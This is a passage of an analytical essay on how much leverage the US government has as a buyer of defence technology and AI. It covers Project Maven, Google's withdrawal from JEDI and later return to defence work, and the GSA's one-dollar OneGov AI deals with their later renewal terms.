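For weapons, the Pentagon remained the dominant buyer but lost many of its suppliers. *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* recounts a 1993 dinner at which Defence Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, Perry, told defence executives that most of their companies would not survive. With the Cold War over, the budget could support roughly one main contractor for each type of equipment, and the government would not block mergers. Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, and Boeing absorbed McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Raytheon took over the defence business of Texas Instruments, one of the original chipmakers. The number of prime contractors fell from 51 to five.

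These mergers reduced the number of sellers, while the government remained the main buyer because missiles and fighter aircraft have no consumer market. Economists call a market with one buyer and one seller a bilateral monopoly. The buyer has less power there than in a monopsony with many competing sellers, which is how the early chip market worked for the government. In 1964, Texas Instruments and Fairchild together had half of chip sales and competed with around 20 other firms, so the government could switch suppliers if it was unhappy with one.

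The Pentagon can threaten to order fewer aircraft from a company that depends on it, but if no other company makes that aircraft, the Pentagon may be unable to carry out the threat without harming its own forces. The Pentagon's 2023 industrial strategy, which the National Academies quote, called for moving away from policies that relied on monopsony power and a narrow group of contractors. Its goal was to bring in technology companies and private investors, over whom the Pentagon has less power.

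### Space launch, where the government stayed important

Rocket companies also found commercial customers, but the US government remained a much larger part of their business than it did for chipmakers. It accounted for 25.2% of SpaceX's revenue in 2023, 24.2% in 2024 and 20.9% in 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026). No other customer provided more than 10%. The 2025 share was about $3.9 billion. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) notes that the company's revenue figure includes xAI and the social network X, so the government's share of the original space business was higher.

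The government probably matters most in launch and spacecraft. Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) reports that SpaceX's space segment, which includes rocket launches and carrying astronauts for NASA, brought in $4 billion in revenue in 2025. If even half of the government's $3.9 billion went to that segment, the government provided about half of the segment's revenue.

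That gives the government leverage. SpaceX warned investors that officials could unilaterally declare it ineligible for new contracts, and that a worse relationship with the administration could hurt its government sales. Some of this risk comes from the government's power to exclude a supplier, which an ordinary customer lacks. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) reports that SpaceX also told investors that appearing too close to the US military could put off foreign and commercial customers, which gives it a reason to keep some distance.

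The government's leverage over SpaceX may be weakening for the same reason it weakened over chipmakers. Starlink, the company's satellite internet business, is now its largest source of revenue, and SpaceX also plans to put computing equipment into orbit. Basenor's *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026) quotes SpaceX as reserving the right to launch its own payloads before its customers', apparently including the government's. SpaceX may never delay an important military satellite, but it would be unlikely to claim this right if most of its income came from the government.

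### Whether AI companies want the Pentagon's business

A small customer can still get good terms if suppliers want to work with it. Bowne tested this for AI by identifying 370 US firms whose products could have military uses and inviting their executives to take a 73-question survey. Executives at 111 of the firms (30%) completed it. He then chose 15 of them to interview, whose companies ranged from never having considered defence work to selling mainly to the Pentagon.

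Many of the firms that Bowne found were attracted to the Pentagon had already worked for it. About 23% had never performed a Pentagon contract, while a quarter earned at least 70% of their revenue from such contracts. Bowne could not draw a random sample because no complete list of AI firms existed, and he cautions that the results describe only the firms that took part. Executives who dislike the military may have ignored the invitation. Most responses came through LinkedIn, where participants could see that a military lawyer was asking.

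About 84% of the firms were small enough to qualify as small businesses for Pentagon contracts. Frontier developers might answer differently, since a contract that transforms a start-up barely affects a company with billions in sales. Still, large chipmakers also told Radack's team that they were interested in serving the government but reluctant if it restricted their commercial business or brought unusual oversight. Both studies suggest that companies will readily sell the Pentagon what they already make but are likely to resist changing the product.

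### Where frontier AI fits

The Pentagon never had a monopsony over frontier AI because the developers, unlike chipmakers in 1962, already had large commercial sales when it became a customer.

A small customer can buy AI more easily than chips in one respect. A chip factory must interrupt large orders to make a special batch, but an AI developer can sell the Pentagon the same model it sells to everyone else. The extra costs are mainly computing power, secure installation and staff with clearances. The Pentagon should therefore find it easier to keep up with commercial AI than it did with commercial chips, if it accepts the standard model. If it wants a model that behaves differently, the developer must do extra work for a customer that provides little of its revenue.

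Classified work is a partial exception, because only the government and its contractors need a model on secret networks. But a developer that refuses the government's terms loses only that business and can keep selling nearly the same model elsewhere, much as a chipmaker in 1963 could keep selling transistors. The government may also have few suppliers to choose from. In February 2026, when Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems, this market was closer to a bilateral monopoly than to the chip market of the early 1960s.

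*When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* argues that classified work will make AI developers increasingly dependent on the government, as it did Lockheed, because they will have to build secure facilities and hire cleared staff, which will make government contracts more attractive to them. That could happen to a developer whose commercial sales stalled. But by the post's own figures, the government's share of Palantir's revenue fell from 58.2% in 2021 to 53.7% in 2025 because its commercial sales grew faster, even though the company was far more established in classified work than any frontier developer.

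## Google's exit from Project Maven and other withdrawals from defence work

Google gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018 because its employees objected to the work, whereas the chipmakers that stayed out of the Pentagon's research programme in 1979 did so mainly for commercial reasons. The Pentagon wanted Google to stay and had much more business to offer, so the case is a useful test of how far the promise of future sales can keep a reluctant supplier.

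### What Google stood to earn from Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones filmed more video than its analysts could watch. It wanted software that would find and label people, vehicles and other objects in the footage. The software could help the people who chose targets or ordered strikes, but it did neither itself.

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, badly wanted Google to take part. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Maven, says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that he first approached the company's research labs, DeepMind and Google Brain, without success. Google Cloud, which was looking for customers, agreed. Cukor hoped it would supply both the algorithms that detected objects and a display, similar to Google Earth, that showed the results on a map.

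Google signed in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a government technology contractor, and neither side announced the deal. When the news came out in March 2018, Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told employees that the contract was "only" for $9 million. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) cites an email from Google's defence sales team that put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. It also mentioned a budget of $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept read this as Google's expected revenue, but the wording fits at least as well with the Pentagon's planned spending on all of Maven, which Google would have had to share with other suppliers.

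Either way, the sums were tiny compared with the 2017 revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet, which was $110.9 billion. The first contract, at $10 million a year, came to about 0.009% of that, and $250 million a year would have been about 0.2%. Greene had more reason to care, because Google Cloud's revenue was a little over $1 billion a quarter, and $250 million a year would have added about 6% to its sales.

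The contract also seemed likely to bring in other business. Google's sales team wrote that the Pentagon was speeding up the company's cloud security certification, which one of them called "priceless", and that Maven was directly related to the Pentagon's plan to move to cloud computing. That plan became the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google therefore had to weigh losing its place in a large new market as well as the $15 million.

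### The employees' revolt and the AI principles

More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Maven and about a dozen resigned, according to Android Authority's *Google to end controversial military AI work after employee backlash* (2018). The signatories asked the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". Academics also warned, in an open letter quoted by Fortune (2018), of a "dangerous alliance" between one country's military and companies that held personal data on people worldwide.

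On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. She reportedly said that the backlash had been bad for the company. Fox Business' *Google won't renew controversial drone project with Pentagon amid employee backlash* also reports her explanation that Google had signed the contract when it was keener on military work.

A rough calculation shows why a dozen resignations could matter. Suppose Google made a 20% profit on its $10 million a year, or $2 million, and each specialist who resigned cost it $500,000 in recruitment and lost work. Four extra resignations would wipe out a year's profit, and a dozen would wipe out three years'. If Google's share of Maven had grown to $100 million a year, cancelling the profit would have taken 40 resignations a year. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the protest succeeded partly because it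 came early, before the work had become a major source of profit for Google.

Google's executives were also worried about publicity. In September 2017, Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues that the press would seize on any hint of AI weapons and that the company should protect the "humanistic" image it had been building. It is hard to say whether fear of losing staff or fear of losing customers' goodwill influenced the decision more, because the employees' public protests caused both problems.

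Six days after Greene's announcement, Google published its AI principles. It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It also said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

This was much less than the employees had asked for. It isn't clear that the principles would have ruled out Maven, because software that labels vehicles for an analyst is not obviously a weapon, and governments disagree about which norms apply to drone surveillance. Google kept the power to decide such cases itself. According to FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven was a ‘little bit of a canary’*, Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, later described the withdrawal as a decision about one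 "discrete contract" and complained that people had wrongly taken it as a refusal to work with the Pentagon.

### What the exit cost the Pentagon

Google left in about the least disruptive way possible. It finished the contract, which gave the Pentagon nine months to find replacements, and helped with the handover. Maven grew in the meantime. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, Maven reached more than 60 sites in 2018, and the military used Google's algorithms in Afghanistan until the contract ended.

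The Pentagon then kept the algorithms and had another company maintain them. In an email that The Intercept (2019) obtained, Walker told staff that the new supplier, which he didn't name, would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google was therefore still renting out computing power for Maven after it stopped developing AI for the project.

Other suppliers were easy to find. More than 100 companies had attended an industry event about Maven in October 2017, and more than a dozen large defence firms offered to take over the work once Google announced it was leaving. Cukor asked Palantir to build the display, and over about six months it developed a pilot in competition with several other firms. The Next Web (2019) relayed a report in December that Palantir was working on Maven under the internal name "Tron". Manson says the company made little money from the project at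 first but valued the foothold. It eventually led to Palantir's billion-dollar contract for the Maven Smart System, which now also uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

Microsoft and Amazon also seem to have taken on some of the work. Data Center Dynamics' *Amazon and Microsoft picked up $50m in US military drone surveillance contracts* reports that Microsoft received $30 million for work starting in 2019 and Amazon $20 million for work starting in 2020. The evidence is indirect, since those subcontracts did not mention Maven but came under the same ECS Federal deals as others that did, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts*.

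Maven lost another supplier after Apple bought a start-up called Xnor.ai in early 2020 and ended the start-up's work on the project, according to The Information's *Apple Ends AI Startup’s Work on ‘Project Maven’ After Acquisition*. By Kraus's account, the company Apple bought was maintaining Google's algorithms. Unlike Google, Apple faced no visible pressure from employees over Maven, but it was less interested in military sales.

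Whether these departures delayed Maven is disputed. Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, told the Center for Public Integrity (*The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley*) that without the industry's best engineers the Pentagon would pay less capable people for a worse product. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of the Maven team wrote that the victims would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video.

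That claim is hard to support. Maven's software was poor while Google was still working on it. The first troops to receive it, in Somalia, found it useless and disconnected it. Even after improvements, more than half of its detections were wrong. Manson describes it as "extremely shonky" for years afterwards. Some of the slow progress may have come from losing Google, but much of it came from immature technology and the old military computers the software had to run on. A fair guess is that Google's exit delayed the display by several months and made the algorithms worse by an unknown amount.

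The Pentagon could replace Google fairly easily because it already had the trained algorithms. If a developer that hosts its own model left, the Pentagon would lose the model as well.

### How the Pentagon responded

Google's departure worried Pentagon officials even though Maven had cost only about $70 million in 2017, out of a defence budget of around $600 billion. Robert Work, who had approved the project as deputy defence secretary, said he was "alarmed", and The Washington Times (2018) reported that he hoped more withdrawals would not follow. An internal memo of 28 June, sent to about 50 officials, warned that the Pentagon was losing the argument with the experts it needed.

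The Pentagon set out to win engineers back. In June 2018 it created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to coordinate military AI, and the center began with humanitarian work such as disaster response. The Pentagon also asked the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel that included Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, to draft ethical principles for military AI, and it adopted a version of them in February 2020. Joshua Marcuse, who managed the review, said the Pentagon had to offer engineers a "meaningful, verifiable commitment" because they were free to work elsewhere.

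So a supplier's exit can put pressure on the buyer even when the buyer can replace the supplier, but the pressure here had limits. The Pentagon kept Maven going, and Marcuse did not expect the review to change its existing policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was trying to make defence work more acceptable to engineers, and it gave up nothing it particularly wanted to do.

### Google's withdrawal from the JEDI competition

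On 8 October 2018 Google announced that it would not bid for JEDI. Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* quotes Google's two reasons: it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and it lacked government certifications that parts of the contract required.

The second reason may have been enough by itself. Firstpost's *Google to no longer bid for $10-billion cloud computing Pentagon data deal* notes that Google had provisional approval to handle government data at a "moderate" level of security, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances. The Pentagon planned to choose a single winner. If Google had a 5% chance of winning the $10 billion contract, its expected revenue was $500 million over ten years, or $50 million a year. Google would have had to pay for a bid and face another fight with its employees to get that chance.

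Google also made clear that it still wanted Pentagon business. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon's $10 Billion Cloud Competition* (2018) quotes a spokesman as saying that the company would have bid for parts of JEDI if the Pentagon had allowed several suppliers. *Google Withdraws Plans to Bid for DoD's JEDI Cloud Contract* (Edwards, 2018) reports that Aileen Black, a Google executive who had worked on the Maven deal, said the company was "heavily pursuing" contracts of that kind. A company that objected to military work on principle would probably not have sought part of the same contract. Google was likely to lose the competition, and its AI principles gave it a more dignified reason to withdraw.

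The Pentagon chose Microsoft for the JEDI contract in October 2019, and Amazon challenged the decision in court. In July 2021 the Pentagon cancelled the contract and decided to buy from several companies instead.

### Other companies that faced protests

Dow Chemical had a much longer and uglier dispute over a contract that was also small for the company, at less than 1% of sales. It began making napalm, an incendiary gel, for US forces in Vietnam in 1965. Students protested against its recruiters on dozens of campuses, and in October 1967 police with clubs broke up a sit-in at the University of Wisconsin. Dow argued that it had a duty to supply the government and kept making napalm until 1969, when another manufacturer won the contract.

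Google had avoided military money before Maven. In late 2013 it bought Schaft, a Japanese robotics company that was competing in a contest run by DARPA. Schaft won the trials that December. Google had said it would honour the existing military contracts of the robotics companies it was buying but did not plan to become a military contractor itself. In 2014 Schaft first gave up its DARPA funding and then left the contest to work on a commercial product. Google was not facing a staff revolt at the time, and the funding was trivial for a company of its size.

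Microsoft and Amazon kept their defence work. In October 2018 Microsoft employees published an anonymous letter urging the company not to bid for JEDI, but it bid anyway. In February 2019 other employees asked it to cancel a $479 million contract to supply the Army with augmented-reality headsets. Chief executive Satya Nadella refused, saying the company would not withhold technology from elected governments. The Army later signed a deal for the headsets worth up to $22 billion. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said in 2018 that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon.

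Both companies had more to lose than Google because they already sold a great deal to the government. They also found a way to handle objections without giving up sales. Manson says many technology companies told employees who disliked government work that they could move to another part of the business. This reduces resignations but does nothing for employees who object to the company doing the work at all.

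In September 2025, Microsoft disabled a set of services to a unit within Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian and two Israeli outlets had reported in August that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft (2025) hired the law firm Covington & Burling to review the allegations and said its standard terms of service prohibited such use. Its president, Brad Smith, told employees about the decision on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*.

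Microsoft's action was narrow. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) called it an important first step and noted that it covered specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft kept its other Israeli business. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* cites intelligence sources who said that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

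Employees had campaigned over the issue for months, and The New Arab reported that a dozen had been fired or arrested after protests. Yet Microsoft acted only after journalists published evidence of a use that broke its rules. That evidence probably made the decision easier to defend to other governments, since the company could say it was enforcing the same terms everywhere and not taking sides in a war.

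### Google's return to defence work

Google never stopped all its work for the Pentagon, and it soon sought more. In 2020 it hired Marcuse, the official who had managed the Pentagon's ethics review, and signed a cybersecurity contract with the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle for the $9 billion cloud contract that replaced JEDI. Google had said four years earlier that it wanted this kind of contract, with several suppliers.

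On 4 February 2025, Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles, along with the one on surveillance. Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the new version, refers to a global competition for leadership in AI and says that democracies should lead it. A letter from Senator Markey's office complained that the post barely acknowledged what the company had dropped, so the post is weak evidence of Google's reasons. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Donald Trump's inauguration.

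The new president was at most part of the reason for the reversal, because Google had accepted the cloud contract more than two years before he returned to office. Attitudes had also begun to shift by then. Manson names the war in Ukraine, where US forces used Maven to find Russian targets for the Ukrainians, as one of several turning points. Later, with language models, the companies had a general-purpose product they could sell to the Pentagon, so they didn't need to build something specially for drones, as Google had for Maven.

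Employees had also lost much of their power to stop such deals. A former Google employee who resigned over Maven said that layoffs had weakened staff across the industry and that Google had shut down the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that employees once used to organise (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Alphabet announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Axios suggested in February 2026 that executives may still worry about a revolt, but another letter from employees did not stop Google from agreeing that spring to supply its models for classified work.

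### Why Google left and then came back

Google could afford to leave Maven because the contract was small, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Dow's napalm contract was small as well, and Dow stayed through years of protest. The clearest difference is that the people who objected to Maven already worked for Google, and some had skills that every other technology company wanted, whereas the students protesting against Dow could only refuse to work there after they graduated. Dow's managers also believed in what they were doing, while Google had been uneasy about military money since at least 2013. The Microsoft protests also suggest that these differences mattered. Far fewer employees signed the letter about headsets than signed the one about Maven, and their managers had publicly committed themselves to defence work.

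Google's return is a better test of whether the Pentagon's money was decisive. A full quarter of the $9 billion cloud contract, spread evenly over the five and a half years it could run, would have brought Google about $410 million a year, or 0.15% of Alphabet's $283 billion revenue in 2022. The $250 million a year in the Maven email would have been 0.2% of Alphabet's 2017 revenue. The potential share of Google Cloud's revenue also fell, from about 6% to 1.6%, because the division had grown so quickly.

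Relative to Google's size, the Pentagon was therefore offering no more when the company returned to defence work than when it left. But accepting the work now had fewer drawbacks. Employees were easier to replace or ignore, competitors had taken the same work without suffering much, and refusing was increasingly the greater political risk.

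## The one-dollar deals for US federal agencies

Six months after Google dropped its weapons pledge, it and its main competitors began selling AI to federal agencies for a dollar or less a year. The offers came under OneGov, a programme the GSA launched in April 2025 to make government-wide deals directly with technology suppliers. These deals test how much leverage a government has as a customer when it has almost no payment to withhold.

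### What the GSA signed

On 6 August 2025 the GSA announced that any federal agency could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot, for $1. According to Washington Technology's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year*, the offer covered OpenAI's most capable models and introductory training. OpenAI also promised not to train its models on what officials typed or on the answers they received.

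Anthropic made the same offer for Claude that month, and Google undercut both at $0.47. According to the GSA, Google's package contained Gemini models, a search tool for an agency's own information, image and video generation, the NotebookLM research tool, ready-made AI agents and a way for staff to build their own. xAI then offered its Grok models at $0.42 for 18 months. Amazon instead offered up to $1 billion in credits for cloud services.

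These prices were per agency, so a department with tens of thousands of employees paid the same $1 as a small commission. FedScoop's later articles give Anthropic's price as $1 per user, but Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) gives it as $1 per agency.

Most of the deals were less direct than OneGov's description suggests. The GSA already had a schedule contract with Carahsoft, a reseller of products from more than 300 companies, and just changed the prices for ChatGPT and Claude in that contract. In November 2025, Perplexity, an AI search company, became the first AI platform to sign with the GSA without a reseller.

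The GSA meant the low prices to be temporary. OpenAI said from the start that agencies would have to sign a paid agreement after a year or lose access, as FedScoop reported in August 2025.

### What the companies bought with the discount

The companies mainly gained users. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, which gave about 3.4 million people access, according to a GSA official quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. Many of those people may rarely have used the products. OpenAI reported more than 1 million users across federal, state and local government, but some of them had no connection to OneGov. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that federal agencies had already more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, before the discounts.

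Security approvals were a second benefit. Cloud services need authorisation under the federal FedRAMP programme, and the GSA began moving AI companies up the queue. By early 2026, ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini for Government and Perplexity had received authorisation at the "Low" level, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*. These approvals can outlast the discount and make later sales easier, because the GSA advises agencies to reuse one another's security approvals for software.

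Federal customers were also useful as references for other buyers. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was the first agency to accept OpenAI's offer. FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide* reported that the department also gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025.

The companies also stood to gain the goodwill of an administration that wanted officials to use American AI. The GSA presented the OpenAI and Google deals as part of President Trump's AI Action Plan, and both companies' chief executives supplied admiring quotes for its announcements. Built In's *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* describes companies competing fiercely for government favour to secure steady revenue and political influence. But the low price did little to protect Anthropic, which had been selling Claude to agencies for a dollar for about six months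 when the president ordered them to stop using it.

It is hard to say how much the companies gave up. The GSA values the savings from its AI deals at $1.4 billion for 3.5 million employees, or $400 per employee. The companies' costs were probably much lower, since an unused licence needs almost no computing power.

### What an agency can threaten when it pays a dollar

At $1 each, 120 orders would bring in $120. Serving the users costs far more, so a company that lost all these customers would save money that year. An agency that wanted to change a developer's conduct could only threaten to withhold future business or to cancel publicly, which might hurt the developer's sales elsewhere.

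Discounts could lead to valuable contracts. The Department of Transportation chose Google's email and office software under a five-year, $89 million contract, which executives at Google and Carahsoft said an earlier OneGov discount had made possible. A developer hoping for many contracts of that size would have had a reason to please the GSA during the discounted year.

However, the agency becomes more dependent on the supplier over the same period. Suppose a competitor offers an equally good model for $200 per employee a year, and switching would cost a one-off $150 per employee for retraining and rebuilding workflows. Over a three-year contract, the existing supplier could charge up to $250 a year before switching saved the agency any money. With 50,000 employees, the agency would pay as much as $7.5 million extra over the three years. These numbers are invented, but a supplier could recover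 the cost of a free year in this way.

Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation, told FedScoop that the companies wanted agencies to build infrastructure and workflows around their products, so that removing those products would take too much time and effort once the price rose.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks habit is a bigger barrier to switching chatbots than technical obstacles are. An employee who has spent months setting up projects in one chatbot will not want to start again in another, even if it is just as good. Tillipman notes that the Federal Acquisition Regulation already warns officials about suppliers that enter with prices below cost, and she advised agencies to negotiate future prices and exit terms before their staff came to rely on the products.

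Lock-in should be weaker when staff already use several products. HHS employees had ChatGPT for a couple of months before they got Claude. If switching to a familiar second product cost $30 per employee instead of $150, the existing supplier in the example could charge only $10 a year more than its competitor. The companies were all trying to make the same officials dependent on them, and each one's discount undermined the others' efforts.

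### The Ask Sage protests

Ask Sage, a small company that sells generative AI tools to the government, challenged the OpenAI and Anthropic deals at GAO in August 2025. GAO is Congress's audit agency, and it also hears companies' protests about federal contracts. Ask Sage had a commercial interest in the challenge, because it would struggle to compete with products that cost a dollar.

Ask Sage argued that an unlimited licence for $1 was out of line with commercial practice and would lock agencies in, preventing full and open competition later. It also said the products did not meet federal security requirements. When the GSA announced Google's deal, Ask Sage protested that too, on much the same grounds, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025).

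The GSA had added ChatGPT to Carahsoft's contract in June 2024, so it argued that in August 2025 it was only changing a price in an existing contract. GAO reviews how agencies award contracts but generally not how they run them afterwards. It accepted the GSA's argument and dismissed the protest over ChatGPT on 18 December in *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025). It dismissed the protest over Claude the same day, in a separate decision also titled *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025).

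An exception covers changes that take a contract beyond its original scope, because otherwise an agency could avoid competition by enlarging old contracts. Ask Sage tried to use this exception, but GAO will hear that complaint only from a company that might bid for the contract itself, and Ask Sage was one of Carahsoft's suppliers. Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025) noted that GAO did not rule on the allegations, including the one about lock-in.

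The outcome leaves a gap in the rules. Small AI companies often sell to the government through a reseller, so they are the most likely to suffer from a competitor's $1 price and the least able to challenge it. A rival reseller might have standing to complain but has little reason to if it hopes to sell the same products.

### What agencies pay now

The offers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were due to end on 30 September 2026. By mid-August, the GSA had agreed to extend some OneGov deals, according to *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (Robles, 2026), but the GSA had not announced what agencies would pay for these three products.

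OpenAI was the first to reach a new agreement, which was reported on 10 September and runs for 27 months from 1 October (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Agencies now pay for what they use, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The GSA obtained a 50% discount with no access fee, minimum order or spending commitment. State, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms.

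Anthropic first extended its old offer to the end of October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). It then agreed to a 40% discount on tokens, also with no minimum (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). The two companies' list prices differ, so the smaller percentage alone does not make this a worse deal than OpenAI's.

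Google kept its price at $0.47 and extended the offer twice, most recently to 28 February 2027, as Will (2026) reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. The table uses the price list in GSA's *Buy SI*, updated on 25 November (the agency now calls AI "super intelligence").

| Supplier | What agencies pay | Until | Who can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | List price for tokens, less 50% | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
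| Anthropic | List price for tokens, less 40% | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal agencies |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |

The critics were right that the dollar price would not last at OpenAI and Anthropic. An agency whose 10,000 employees each use $20 of tokens a month at list price would now pay OpenAI $1.2 million a year, half the list price. If AI agents tripled that use, the bill would be $3.6 million. The discount doesn't cap how many tokens an agency uses, and it doesn't stop a supplier from raising its list price unless the contract forbids that.

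Costs are hard to forecast under this kind of pricing. Wilkinson cites the research firm Gartner, which complains that suppliers do not make clear how they count and bill tokens, and an analyst at Forrester, another research firm, who warns that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. The GSA tells agencies to set usage limits. In April 2026, ProPublica compared the AI discounts with earlier technology bargains and warned that costs might rise sharply.

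Still, a company that was sure agencies could not leave would have little reason to halve its prices for more than two years without asking for a commitment in return. Competition is the most likely explanation, since an agency that thought OpenAI too expensive could use Gemini for $0.47. Google may have kept its price low to win over users from the two companies that had started charging.

Agencies can also avoid relying on one supplier by using USAi, the GSA's own platform, which offers models from several companies. But USAi is no longer free either. Will (2026), in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, reported in September that agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of what they use.

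### Whether HHS could do without Claude

The best evidence of dependence comes from HHS, which lost access to Claude and later regained it. In March 2026, after the president's order, HHS told employees they could no longer log in from that day. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* quotes an employee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS, who said the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". The FDA began moving its internal chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Google's Gemini.

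The State Department, like HHS, said it would remove Claude, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026). A court then blocked the order, and the GSA restored Anthropic's products on 3 April, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

By October HHS was using Claude again and wanted to keep it. With the $1 offer about to end, it published a notice that it would give Anthropic a temporary contract without competition (Alder, 2026, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*). HHS argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis. Several other products do these things, including ChatGPT, which HHS had already given its staff.

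The argument was also circular, because HHS defined its requirement as continuing its existing Claude service, which only Anthropic could supply. Tillipman read the notice as an admission of dependence and doubted that the inconvenience of switching normally justifies skipping a competition.

HHS had managed without Claude in the spring, so "dependence" means that switching would be disruptive and unpopular. Employees may also have found Claude better than the alternatives, in which case HHS would want to keep it even if switching caused no disruption. It is unclear from the notice which reason mattered more. Either one weakens the department's negotiating position, and publicly announcing that no other product will do weakens it further.

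HHS plans to recover some of that position by holding a competition for a multi-supplier contract. The result will test lock-in better than the temporary award. If Claude's share of the department's spending falls when a competitor offers a better model or a lower price, the department's dependence on Claude was mild. Even then, some officials may keep using a product after their agency drops it. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

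### Whether buying as one customer paid off

Officials argue that agencies used to waste their bargaining power by negotiating separately, often paying different prices for the same software. Laura Stanton, acting head of the GSA's contracting arm in summer 2026, said this also left them with different terms and conditions. Patrick Newbold, chief information officer of the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, called a single negotiation for the whole government a "no-brainer". GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update* claims discounts of up to 90% on common software, along with consistent terms and standard licences.

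By September 2026, the GSA put total savings at $1.68 billion, including $1.4 billion from AI. That figure probably overstates what agencies saved, because the GSA seems likely to have compared the dollar price with the normal price of the same licences, including licences that agencies would never have bought at full price. An agency that would have paid for 5,000 licences but accepted 50,000 for a dollar saved the price of 5,000. The value of the other 45,000 depends on how much useful work people did with them.

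The deals let agencies try several products before committing money to any of them. Agencies had to pay for integration and maintenance themselves, but Emily Murphy, a former head of the GSA, argues that they would have had those costs even if they had bought the software at full price. Her argument is fair for an agency that already wanted the software, but less so for one that started a project only because the licence was free.

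Tillipman objects that the government gave up its leverage to get the discount. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote in March 2026. That now looks too strong, because at renewal the GSA got half-price tokens from OpenAI and included its own terms for protecting government data. But OpenAI may not have minded those terms much, so they are weak evidence of leverage over its conduct. The GSA issued broader rules for new AI contracts soon afterwards (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), and these will be a harder test.

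Horton raises a different problem with central buying. The GSA negotiates the agreement, but each agency has its own needs and has to live with the supplier's performance. He wanted the people who used the product to have the power to enforce the contract. The GSA and OpenAI reply that agencies still deal directly with the supplier, but an agency with a complaint about a $1 licence gains no real leverage by withholding payment.

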